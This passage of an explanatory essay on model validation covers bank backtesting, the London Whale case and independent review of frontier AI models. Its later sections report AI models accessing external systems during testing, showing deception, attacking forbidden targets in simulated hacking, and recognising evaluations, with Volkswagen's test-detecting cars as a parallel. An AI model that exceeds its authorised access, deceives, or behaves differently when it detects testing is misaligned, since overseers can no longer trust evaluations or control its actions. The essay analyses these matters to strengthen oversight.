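An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone by chance about 11% of the time. A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate stays green about 44% of the time. If daily results follow a normal distribution, that model's limit is about 12% too low.

Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If the yellow zone started at seven exceptions, only 1.4% of accurate models would leave the green zone, but the model with a true rate of 2% would stay there 76% of the time. The committee chose three zones because no single boundary keeps both errors low. More data would help. With 1,000 days of results and a boundary at 15 exceptions, an accurate model would fail about 8% of the time and the 2% model would pass about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and the bank's portfolio, its model and the markets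 may all change in that time.

A bank also can't tell from the count what went wrong. The committee's examples of causes include an overseas office whose positions the bank records incorrectly, and a computer that divides by 250 when it should divide by 225. Both are verification failures, because the bank has implemented its model incorrectly. If markets stop moving together as the model assumes, the model itself may be wrong, which is a validation failure. Some exceptions happen by chance. Because an exception can have any of these causes, banks have to document and explain every exception, and can backtest parts of their trading business separately to find the source.

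The test does not account for the size of exceptions. With a $10 million limit, a loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $200 million each count once, although the committee tells supervisors to worry more about the second. The test also has no penalty for too few exceptions, so a bank that sets its limit far too high will stay in the green zone, even though the limit is a poor guide to its risk.

### Status of the rules in December 2026

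The US rule for trading risk adds a bank's VaR to a second VaR based on a past period of stress, and multiplies the total by at least 3. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a Federal Reserve study, explains that five exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.4 and ten or more raise it to 4. If the total is $500 million, ten exceptions increase this part of the bank's required capital from $1.5 billion to $2 billion.

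The Basel Committee has since revised its international standard, which countries have to adopt through their own rules, and set January 1, 2023 as the effective date. The revised version, *Internal models approach*, keeps the 250 days and the zone boundaries but calls the yellow zone amber. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2 and applies to a different measure, expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days.

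The revised standard adds tests for each trading desk. A desk can no longer use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year, or more than 30 against a lower limit that losses are expected to exceed on 2.5% of days. The 12-exception threshold is lenient. According to the committee's probabilities, a desk with exceptions on 4% of days, four times the intended rate, would stay within it about 80% of the time.

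Each desk also has to compare two calculations of its daily profit or loss, one from its risk model and one from the systems the bank uses to price its trades. The two sets of results must rank the days similarly, with a correlation above 0.80 for a green result, and have a closely matching overall spread. This comparison is closer to verification because it checks whether the risk model leaves out something that affects prices. It uses all 250 days rather than only the few with exceptions, but it cannot show whether the model predicts future losses well.

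US regulators proposed their own revision in March 2026. Banks would use a standard formula by default, and could use internal models only with a supervisor's approval and only for desks where the models are robust enough, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher. The agencies took comments until June 18, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-9* (2026). Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected the central bank to finalise the rules that month. Until the rules are final, the existing multipliers of 3 to 4 remain in force in the United States.

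### The failures of 2007 and 2020

In the third quarter of 2007, at the start of the global financial crisis, the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceptions, its first since 1998. An accurate model would average fewer than one exception per quarter. Credit Suisse had seven, compared with two in the first half of the year, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*.

The clean record at UBS should have raised questions, because an accurate 1% limit would produce about 20 exceptions in more than eight years. Having none suggests that the limit was too high for ordinary markets, or that other income in the bank's results, such as fees, hid some of the losses. The Basel test would still have put the model in the green zone throughout.

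*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found a similar pattern at large American banks. Their limits were too cautious before and after the financial crisis, but exceptions during it were "excessive and clustered". The clustering matters because the Basel probabilities assume that exceptions are independent from day to day. An earlier version of the study, *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), also tested GARCH models, which raise their volatility forecasts soon after a large market move. These models had fewer exceptions during the crisis and no clusters, so the banks' exceptions were probably due in part to their own models.

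The exceptions during the pandemic crash of 2020 are harder to blame on the models. Abboud and colleagues counted 57 exceptions at nine of the largest US banks in the first quarter, or 6.3 per bank, about ten times the expected number. Losses on those days came to $6.3 billion, assuming the banks had kept the previous day's portfolios. On March 12, the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, rose by 24.9 points, whereas on 99% of days in the earlier crisis it had risen by no more than 7.

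To test whether the exceptions came from bad models or unusual markets, the researchers ran several simple models on an equal mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best GARCH models had six exceptions. Models based on the range of the previous year's returns had nine, and a GARCH model with week-old data and settings from 2019 had 11. Because the banks' average was close to the best result, the study attributes most of the exceptions to market conditions. It also treats the rise in the GARCH models' weight on the latest market surprise, from 0.29 to 0.39 during the crash, as a sign that markets had changed. This is weak evidence on its own, because the margins of error are about as large as the difference.

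The comparison suggests that the banks' models were about as good as the alternatives, but it is weaker evidence that they were good enough. The banks may also have had fewer exceptions because they tended to set high limits. If even the best available model underestimates losses in a crash, a bank shouldn't rely on any of these models alone to limit those losses.

US regulators prevented a $3.3 billion increase in required capital by first capping the banks' multipliers at their earlier values and later excluding all exceptions from March 6 to March 27. Their argument was reasonable, because demanding more capital during a crash can make the crash worse. The 1996 framework also allowed for a sudden change in markets, since ten exceptions with one cause are weaker evidence of a bad model than ten with separate causes. But the cap was probably better than the exclusion, because it delayed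 the increase while keeping the exceptions in the count.

### The population stability index

Trading desks discovered within days that conditions had changed. A bank that uses the loan formula has to wait up to a year to find out who defaulted, so it also monitors the applicants. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which divides them into bins and compares the current share in each bin, *q*, with the original share, *p*:

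PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q*/*p*)

Suppose half of the original applicants spent less than 30% of their income on debts and half spent more. Now the split is 60/40. The index is

(0.6 − 0.5) ln(0.6/0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5)

which is 0.018 + 0.022, or about 0.04. Neither term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

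By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.04 is a small shift. These thresholds ignore sample size. With ten bins and only 100 new applicants, the index averages roughly 0.09 even if the population has not changed. The index also depends on the choice of bins. If everyone in the upper half moved from spending 35% of their income on debts to spending 60%, the index with these two bins would remain at zero.

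A more serious limitation is that the index uses only inputs. Suppose 2% of the low-debt group and 6% of the high-debt group used to default, for an average of 4%. A recession raises these rates to 5% and 15%. If borrowers are still split evenly between the groups, the index is zero, although the average default rate has risen to 10% and the formula's estimates are far too low.

Conversely, if the split moves to 60/40 but each group still defaults at its old rate, the index rises to 0.04 even though the formula is as accurate as before for each group. Both cases are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to. The index can detect a change in who applies, but detecting a change in how likely similar applicants are to default requires data on outcomes.

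Banks can shorten the wait by tracking early signs of trouble, such as borrowers who miss their first payment. These signs can also mislead. During the pandemic, many lenders let borrowers postpone payments, so a borrower who had lost a job might not have missed a payment. It therefore makes sense to use the index and early payments to decide when to investigate, but to wait for the defaults before concluding that the formula still works.

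### Confirmation and fitness for use

In 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that researchers can confirm a model of an open system but never validate it. A system is open in this sense if factors outside the model, or factors nobody has fully measured, can affect it. They were writing about the earth sciences, where researchers use computer models to predict, for example, how groundwater will move. They used "verification" to mean proving that a model is true, and objected that scientists often used "validation" to imply much the same. Confirmation is weaker because successful predictions support a model but cannot prove it, however many there are.

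One of their reasons is that different models can make the same predictions. For example, with constant heating, the hospital ward settles at *P*/*k* degrees above the outside temperature, where *P* is the heater's power and *k* is the rate of heat loss per degree. If the ward is 20 degrees warmer than outside, the heater could be supplying 1,000 watts to a room that loses 50 watts per degree, or 2,000 watts to a room that loses 100. Another month of the same readings would support both models equally, so an engineer could have the wrong model and still predict every reading correctly. But if the hospital adds a 500-watt heater, the first model predicts a rise of 10 degrees and the second a rise of 5.

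Another reason is that every prediction also depends on assumptions about the conditions. If the ward turns out colder than predicted, the equation may be wrong, or somebody may have left the door open. A correct prediction doesn't prove the equation is right either, because an error in the equation and an error in the assumed conditions can cancel out.

Defenders of validation reply that calling a model validated means only that it is fit for a stated use. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC ask banks to judge a model's performance "relative to model objectives and business use", which does not require the model to be true. If the hospital only wants to know whether the existing heater keeps the ward warm enough, either model is adequate. The loan formula can be useful without fully explaining why people default. If validation required proof of truth, nobody could validate any scientific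 theory, and the term would not help anyone choose between models.

This reply is a convincing defence of the word, but it does not solve the whole problem. The stated use is in the future, so a claim of fitness is also a prediction about an open system. UBS needed a limit that would hold in a credit crisis, and its years without an exception did not include one like 2007. The reply is strong when a bank uses a model in familiar conditions and can stop using it when those conditions change. It is much weaker for a model meant to protect the bank in a crisis, because past results may include few crises or none.

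Bank validation is therefore best treated as a judgement with conditions and an end date. Reviewers might approve the loan formula for one year, for personal loans only, and require a new review if unemployment rises by two percentage points. They would still rely on confirmation, but would decide in advance when to stop.

### What backtesting needs

Backtesting gives good evidence about a model's future performance only under four conditions:

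- Outcomes have to be frequent. Even with 250 a year, the Basel test often misses a model with twice the intended rate of exceptions. Ten good years reveal almost nothing about a failure that should happen once in 1,000 years, as the 3/*n* bound implies, and for catastrophic AI risks there is no record of outcomes to count.
- Feedback has to be prompt. A trading desk gets its result the next day and can correct its model within weeks. A lender that waits a year for defaults may have made thousands of bad loans before it discovers the problem.
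- The model has to stay fixed. Many VaR models take in new market data regularly, so the backtest applies to the whole procedure, including the updates. If a bank replaces that procedure, the earlier results no longer count.
- Conditions have to be comparable. Results from calm markets are weak evidence about a crash, and defaults among salaried borrowers are weak evidence about the self-employed.

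## Independent review and the power to stop a model

Backtests and stability measures protect a bank only if somebody acts on a bad result. Effective challenge is meant to ensure that somebody does. Under the 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, it depends on reviewers with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to judge them objectively, and the standing to get the model changed.

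### What each condition contributes

Reviewers without technical expertise can still catch broken procedures. Someone who knows no statistics can ask whether the loan formula is in the inventory and whether last year's reviewers got the changes they asked for. But that person will not notice that the loan data from 2015 to 2019 cover a period with no recession.

A review that isn't independent can still find plain mistakes. The formula's developer can recalculate the 2.9% and find a mistyped weight as easily as an outsider can, and may know better where to look. Independence matters more for questions of judgement, such as whether five good years are enough data, because a developer who says no has to start again. The Federal Reserve allowed for this in 2011 by letting developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically.

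Standing is the hardest condition to do without. If reviewers find a fault and nobody has to act on it, the bank goes on using the faulty model. Outsiders can sometimes make up for a lack of standing by publishing their findings, but a bank's own reviewers usually can't.

The 2011 guidance named slightly different conditions: incentives, competence and influence. "Incentives" covers more than independence, because a reviewer with no stake in the result has no reason to approve a bad model but may also have no reason to search thoroughly for its faults.

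The 2026 guidance adds that the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation. This is sensible for a small bank whose only two statisticians work together. However, it makes an examiner's job harder, because the examiner can check a reporting line quickly but has to read the review to judge its rigour. The guidance also lets a bank use a model before validation is finished if the need is urgent, provided the bank considers controls such as limits on use.

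### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The traders worked in the London branch of the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's spare deposits. One trader held such large positions that rivals called him the London Whale. The main accounts are the bank's task force report of January 2013 and a US Senate subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* of March 2013.

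In January 2012 the whole bank was over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $125 million, largely because of these trades. At the end of the month the bank approved a new model for the CIO, and the unit's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. According to the Senate report, the traders roughly tripled the portfolio in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion. In April the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for that quarter. It returned to the old model in May and corrected the figure to $129 million.

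The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates. *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the bank's finding that the formula "divided by their sum instead of their average". If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average of 105 gives 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum of 210 gives 4.8%. The error therefore halved the measured movement and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

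This was a verification failure, because the spreadsheet did not do what its designer intended. The bank could not establish how much the error had lowered the total VaR, or whether it affected every instrument, so the error may not explain the whole fall, even though both involve a factor of two. The positions lost the money, and the low VaR made it easier to keep and enlarge them. Calleam's *J.P. Morgan Chase & Co*, an entry in a catalogue of failed projects, therefore overstates the spreadsheet's role when it suggests that this may be the largest loss directly attributable to Excel. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) is more careful, and reports that the bank put only part of the blame on the error.

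Validation also failed, because even a correct VaR was the wrong measure for this portfolio. It estimated losses over one day, while the bank needed to know what it could lose on positions too large to sell in a day, or even a month. On April 10 the portfolio lost about $400 million, six times the VaR the bank had reported for the first quarter and three times the corrected one. Another of the bank's measures, which estimated extreme losses over a year, had already reached $6.3 billion, but the CIO's senior market risk officer dismissed the numbers as "garbage". That figure was close to the final loss partly by luck, since the measure was not a forecast, but the measure suited this portfolio much better than VaR did.

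JPMorgan had a separate Model Review Group whose job was to catch such problems. The task force's findings, which Calleam reprints, describe how its challenge failed:

- The group concentrated on the method and on test results that the CIO had supplied. It required only limited backtesting and did not analyse the results well enough.
- It did not compare the new model's results with the old one's. It reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate.
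- It noticed that the manual spreadsheets were "error prone" and approved the model anyway, on condition that the CIO automate them. Nobody checked whether this had happened, and it never did.

The bank's report also found some evidence that the group hurried because the CIO was over its limit, and that this may have made the group more willing to overlook the operational flaws. The group had the authority to refuse approval but accepted a promise instead. It could easily have written an approval that expired after 60 days unless the CIO had automated the spreadsheets.

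Independence was weak elsewhere too. The man who built the model reported to the trading side, and the CIO relied on him to run it once it was in use. He had never built a VaR model before and did not get the help he asked for. The unit's risk managers saw themselves more as the model's customers than as partly responsible for it. Risk limits did not stop the traders either. The Senate report counts more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. According to the magazine CFO, the task force concluded that even the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told".

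The case gives some support to both sides of the 2026 change. A separate review group did not protect JPMorgan, so structure alone is not enough. But the model's creator reported to the people whose risk the model measured, and an examiner can see that fault on an organisation chart. The exception for urgent needs is more worrying, because a bank that is over its risk limit can always describe a new model as urgent.

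### Safety reviews inside AI developers

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also review their own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group has access to the models and the people who built them, so its expertise is probably the best available. However, its independence is limited because its members work for a company that earns money from releases, and its formal authority is limited to giving advice.

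That framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A review just before public release would have come too late for this incident, which happened during internal testing.

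OpenAI's new process addresses that gap. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company announced that it now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. But OpenAI writes each safety case and decides whether to accept it, so Leveson's worry about confirmation bias fully applies.

OpenAI's decision not to release a model is the best evidence that internal review has some force. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

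JPMorgan's reviewers also found a serious flaw but let the model through, so OpenAI's decision counts in favour of its process. Still, it is only one decision, and outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers overruled executives who wanted to release the model or everyone agreed that it was a poor product. The delay was also short, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A refusal that delayed a release by half a year while a competitor took the company's customers would be a stronger test of the reviewers' authority.

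### What outside evaluators can see

Some developers let outside organisations test a model before release. One of the best known is METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR had access to the model for about four weeks before release. OpenAI also let METR read the model's reasoning traces (the text it produces while working towards an answer) and answered questions about the model's training. METR could therefore check some assumptions that it could not have tested just by sending the model questions.

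METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed these conditions and the limits of its conclusions. But an evaluator that cannot stop a release gets its influence from being able to publish, and OpenAI also controlled publication.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and asked METR to review the argument as well as the model. METR agreed that the risk was very low but published its disagreements with parts of the reasoning. Such a review is closer to effective challenge than a set of test scores is, although Anthropic chose the reviewer and the subject.

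The depth of access matters because a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot examine how the model produces those outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need access to a model's internal values, the ability to retrain it, and documents about its development. An auditor who can retrain a model can find out, for instance, whether it lacks a dangerous skill or has only learned to refuse requests to use it. The argument is convincing about what deeper access makes possible, but there is less evidence about how many serious faults it would reveal in practice.

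### Government testing and the European code

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the strongest government evaluator. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, and its funding does not depend on developers. But it needs their cooperation, because it tests models by agreement and cannot block a release.

The US government has shown that it can stop a model. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and let them return on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing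 system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The American government has plenty of standing, but it is hard to judge its expertise or its independence from politics. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't prepare for it, and nobody else can tell whether a model passed because it was safe.

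The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is realistic, since there are few such evaluators, but it makes the requirement weakest where expertise is scarcest. The code gives evaluators no power to block a model, but under the Act the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

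Developers write these duties into their own documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices align with the European code and California's frontier AI law. The California law requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

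### Proposals for audits and new laws

An audit would check the developer's claims and practices as well as test the model. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, similar to the best outside testing today. The highest, which nobody has yet shown how to carry out, is continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Defining levels is useful because "audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week of questions to a year of inspections.

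OpenAI has backed mandatory national safety requirements and two California bills, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. A company's support for a bill is weak evidence of how strict the bill is, because common standards can protect the public but can also protect a large developer from smaller rivals that cannot afford the auditors.

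Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, and none was law on December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they demand first:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
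- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would see a model during development, which is when OpenAI's August incident happened. They might also grow close to the people they work beside, as JPMorgan's risk managers did.

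### Whether outside reviewers should have a veto

Supporters of a veto argue that a developer gets most of the profit from a release, while other people bear much of the harm if the model helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Competition strengthens the incentive to release, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even honest internal reviewers can feel the pressure that JPMorgan's group felt.

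Outside reviewers have incentives too, especially if the developer chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. Measuring pollution is far easier than judging an AI model, but the result is a strong reason not to let developers pick their own auditors.

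Opponents of a veto are right that its value depends on the reviewers' expertise. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and reviewers block 70% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. They stop 3.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so most of their vetoes are mistakes. The veto is still worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, which is easy to believe if the danger is a catastrophe. But if the reviewers cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones and block 10% of both, they stop 19 safe models for each dangerous one.

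Regulators who lack experts may also end up relying on the company's, and a veto that depends on the company's own employees would offer little protection. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and a congressional inquiry in 2020 found conflicts of interest in the arrangement.

Outside reviewers with access to a model's parameters could leak them, but auditors can work on the developer's premises and computers, so review can go ahead without giving them copies. Delay is a stronger objection to independent review. A blocked update may contain the fix for a fault in the model people are already using, and a reviewer who is blamed for every disaster but not for slow repairs will tend to block too many updates.

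A general veto over AI releases would be hard to justify while so few people can do the reviewing. It would be much easier to justify a public body that could delay a model's release for a fixed period, on written grounds limited to severe harms. The developer would neither choose nor pay the reviewers. To extend the delay, the body would have to publish its reasons, and the developer could appeal. Many bad models would still reach the market, but reviewers could hold up a release instead of relying on a promise of later improvements.

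## When the model under evaluation does not stay the same

Reviewers who can hold up a release still need their findings to apply to the model that people end up using. Bank validation mostly takes this for granted. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that SR 11-7 and similar rules assume, largely without saying so, that a validated model stays stable between reviews. The assumption combines three premises:

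1. The system that reviewers test is the system that people use.
2. The system behaves in use as it did under test.
3. People use the system only in the ways that reviewers considered.

A bank can easily make sure that the loan formula it uses is the one it tested, because the formula is three numbers and a few lines of code. This is harder with a vendor's model. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund whose trading signals depend on another company's language model. If that company upgrades the model, the fund's returns may change without triggering an alert, because no single part of the fund's system has broken.

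The loan formula also behaves the same way under test and in use, because it cannot respond to being tested. It gives an applicant the same chance of default whether a loan officer or a bank examiner enters the figures. Its accuracy can still fall as borrowers change.

Banks have the most trouble with the third premise, so they set limits on a model's use and enforce some of those limits with software.

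### What can change without retraining

A frontier model's parameters, or weights, are only one part of the system people use. The system also includes written instructions, tools such as a web browser, a memory of earlier work, and a limit on how much computation the model can use on a task. A developer or customer can change any of these without retraining the model.

Among evaluators, "elicitation" means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Simon Willison, a programmer, reports on his blog how much elicitation affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. Anthropic gives a smaller example in its system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two examples in which different instructions made a model safer. The weights stayed the same in each row of the table.

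| Model and task | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Software that keeps the model's reasoning between requests | Score of 62.7% | Score of 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on difficult web searches | Several agents instead of one | Score of 83.7% | Score of 86.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated office work | A policy on when to ask for the user's approval | Harmful outcomes in 18.8% of runs | Harmful outcomes in 8.0% |
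| GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges | A more explicit ban on using the internet | Attacks on forbidden targets in 12% of runs | Attacks in 0.4% |

Using several agents usually takes more computation, but better elicitation does not always cost more. The higher ARC-AGI-3 score cost $19,000 to produce, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

Safeguards can change the results too. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because safeguards against hacking interfered with tasks that involved no hacking.

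Some evaluators of the earlier Fable 5 were partly testing a different model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's apps sent any prompt the safeguards flagged to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered it. One of these apps, which some evaluators used, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. An evaluator who did not search the log would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

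The right setup for a test depends on what the reviewer wants to know. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort", according to the announcement quoted in Fortune (2026). A maximum is useful for estimating what a determined attacker could do with the model. It is a poor guide for a bank that plans to run the model at low effort to save money, so the bank also needs results from its own setup.

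### Variation between runs

A language model can also give different answers when nothing in the system has changed, because it chooses each word partly at random. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, measure this by running the same prompt many times, each time without any memory of earlier runs, and counting how often each answer occurs. They compare two sets of runs with the total variation distance

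*D* = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

where *p* and *q* are an answer's shares in the two sets, and the sum runs over all the answers.

Suppose a bank asks a model to rate one borrower 200 times, and it answers "low risk" in 75% of runs, "medium" in 20% and "high" in 5%. The bank then edits the instructions and runs the prompt another 200 times, and the shares become 60%, 25% and 15%. The distance between the two sets of answers is half the sum of the changes in share, (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. Two sets of 200 runs from an unchanged system would differ by about 0.04 on average, so the edit almost certainly had an effect.

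Repeated sampling therefore helps reviewers tell random variation from a real change, but it can miss rare answers. By the 3/*n* bound, an answer that never appears in 200 runs could still have a rate of up to 1.5%. Garcia-Lorite and Merino add that the results apply only to the model, prompt and settings tested, and that nobody outside the supplier can check whether runs of a closed model are independent.

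### Fixed versions, triggers and margins

The simplest way to keep the tested system in use is to fix the version. For a frontier model, the version record has to cover the instructions, tools, safeguards and computing budget as well as the weights. Fixing the version works for a system that reads tax forms and starts afresh with each one, but it works less well for an assistant that remembers past conversations, because its memory changes every day. A customer also cannot keep a version running after the supplier withdraws it.

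When a change is unavoidable, it can trigger a new evaluation. A bank might repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model, or somebody edits the instructions or adds a tool. A predetermined change plan could set out which tests each change needs. This works only if somebody notices the change, and the hedge fund in the example would not have noticed its supplier's upgrade. The fund could run a few hundred stored prompts every week and compare the answers with earlier ones, but it would miss any change that did not affect the answers to those prompts.

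A safety margin allows for performance that the tests failed to elicit. Suppose a developer believes a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, but adds them at 30% to leave a margin of 20 points. A model that scores 25% with ordinary software would not get the safeguards. If better software then added 37 points, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, users could reach 62%. A margin is useful only if it is larger than the gains people are likely to find after the test, and developers have no reliable way to predict those gains. Past gains are a reasonable starting point, though a margin of 37 points would put stronger safeguards on many harmless models.

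### Volkswagen and tests that a system can recognise

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

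The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the cars behaved differently on the road. Researchers worry that language models may also behave differently in use than in tests, because many models can detect that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed its software to recognise tests solely so that the car would behave differently during them. A language model, by contrast, usually learns to recognise tests from its training, much as it learns to recognise a poem or a legal contract, and it may not behave differently when it does. Evaluation awareness is therefore weaker evidence of a problem in a language model than test-detecting software is in a car. It is also harder to investigate, because a language model has no line of code that detects tests.

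### How evaluators measure awareness

One way to measure whether models can recognize a test is to ask them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from an evaluation, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. For each model they calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation (ties count as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three major developers scored higher than its predecessors.

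Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly and the questions suit them. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

Evaluators can also read a model's reasoning and count the runs in which it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at the second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. These figures probably underestimate how often the models recognise a test, since a model may do so without mentioning it.

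Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for unspoken awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. Anthropic has a judge model assess whether awareness influenced a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such a link in 43% of test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35% with Mythos 5.1.

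The three methods measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable. They all suggest that awareness is common in current models and has been increasing. Cheema objects that Anthropic's system card does not report whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, which readers need to know to interpret the other results.

### Whether behaviour changes

Most of the evidence so far suggests that recognising a test has only a small effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Sonnet 5, even though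 the model mentions tests much more often than its predecessors did.

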